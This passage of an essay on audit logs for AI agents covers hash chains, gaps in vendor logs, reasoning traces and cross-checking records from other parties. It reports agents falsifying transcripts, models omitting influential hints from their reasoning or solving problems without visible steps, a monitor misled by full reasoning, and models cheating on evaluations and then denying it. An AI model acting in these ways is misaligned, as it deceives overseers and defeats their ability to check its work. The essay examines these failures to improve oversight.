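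The paper calls the overhead "modest" but gives no measurements. Measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the word is fair for such systems. In their tests, an ordinary log entry took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, and a fully protected one took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Most of the extra storage was for more detailed fields rather than cryptography. *AuditWeave* found its hash chain 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list, but the added time is still negligible next to a model call, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

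The prototype's main weakness is that it doesn't lodge a hash with an outsider, which the design leaves optional. Without an outside hash, someone who cuts off the last hundred entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and someone who controls the file can rebuild the whole chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that auditors can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log.

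The prototype also leaves encryption and access control to whoever installs it. The paper does not mention salting the hashes, so an outsider who obtained the log could probably use them to guess short, predictable requests. The team has not yet studied how auditors would use such a log in practice.

### Missing and false entries

Hashes protect only the entries that reach the log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a flaw left some file accesses by Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant out of customers' audit logs before Microsoft reportedly fixed it in August 2025. Datadog Security Labs, a security company's research team, found that some administrative changes to agents in Copilot Studio produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A hash chain would not have revealed either gap. An employer that found no entry for a confidential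 file might have wrongly concluded that nobody had used Copilot to read it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness. If an agent's action bypasses the recording software, the log won't contain it. They suggest running that software on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make it much harder for the vendor to switch off the recording unnoticed, but they haven't built it yet.

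Entries can also be false from the start. METR found that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Hashing those transcripts as the software wrote them would not have exposed the false passages, because a hash only shows whether text has changed since it was hashed.

The best protection against false entries is to keep the recording software out of the agent's reach. In *aiAuthZ*, a separate machine decides whether to allow each tool call and logs its own decision, so the agent doesn't write the record of what it did. This helps only while the recording machine is secure. If an attacker takes it over, investigators can still trust entries whose hashes outsiders already held, but not anything the machine writes afterwards.

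People write false entries too, and a digital signature on the manager's approval would prove only that someone used the manager's key.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

An investigator who turns to a model's reasoning trace because a log is doubtful or incomplete may not find the reason for the answer there. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises an April 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

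Those figures may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful. But an investigator who sees only the trace still might not learn that there was a hint.

Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in the institute's mathematics tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends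 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Reading twelve years as two is a far smaller step than solving a competition problem, so the recruitment agent could easily make that mistake without mentioning it. The trace could then be complete and unaltered but contain nothing useful, though the tool call would still show the 2.

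A full trace can even mislead a reviewer. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records tested, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests, reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to judge the actions before reading the model's account of them.

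Asking the model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. The institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and found that all five cheated. When questioned, they identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

### Records that other parties hold

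Other companies' records can reveal failures that hashes miss. The tool operator has its own 09:14 entry, which records the 2 it received and the score of 41. If the vendor changes its entry to 12, the two logs won't match, even if the vendor never gave anyone a hash.

Comparing totals can reveal events that one side never logged. Suppose the tool operator bills the vendor for 83,400 calls in May, but the vendor's log contains only 83,112. An auditor would then know to look for 288 missing calls. Some may be failed attempts or tests, but the vendor would have to explain them. Invoices are good evidence because the operator has no reason to leave out a call it can bill for, and the vendor wouldn't want to pay for calls that didn't happen.

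Two records are independent only if they have separate origins. If the vendor's software sends the same false statement to the employer and the model provider, their logs will agree but both will be wrong.

A second copy must also still exist when someone checks the log. When the model provider deletes the three requests, it could keep a salted hash of each and give the vendor the salts. Months later, the vendor could then prove that its copy matched what the provider received, without the provider storing any applications. A dated list of salted hashes held by an outside party could narrow a dispute like the one over deleted ChatGPT chats, because it would show how many chats existed on a given day and which of the surviving ones had changed.

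The applicant could also hold a copy. With the rejection letter, the employer could send the fields about the applicant, the salts for those fields, and the 20 or so hashes that link the entry to a root hash held by an outsider. The file would be smaller than most photographs. If the vendor deleted its log on 15 November, the applicant could still prove in December that the tool call had contained a 2.
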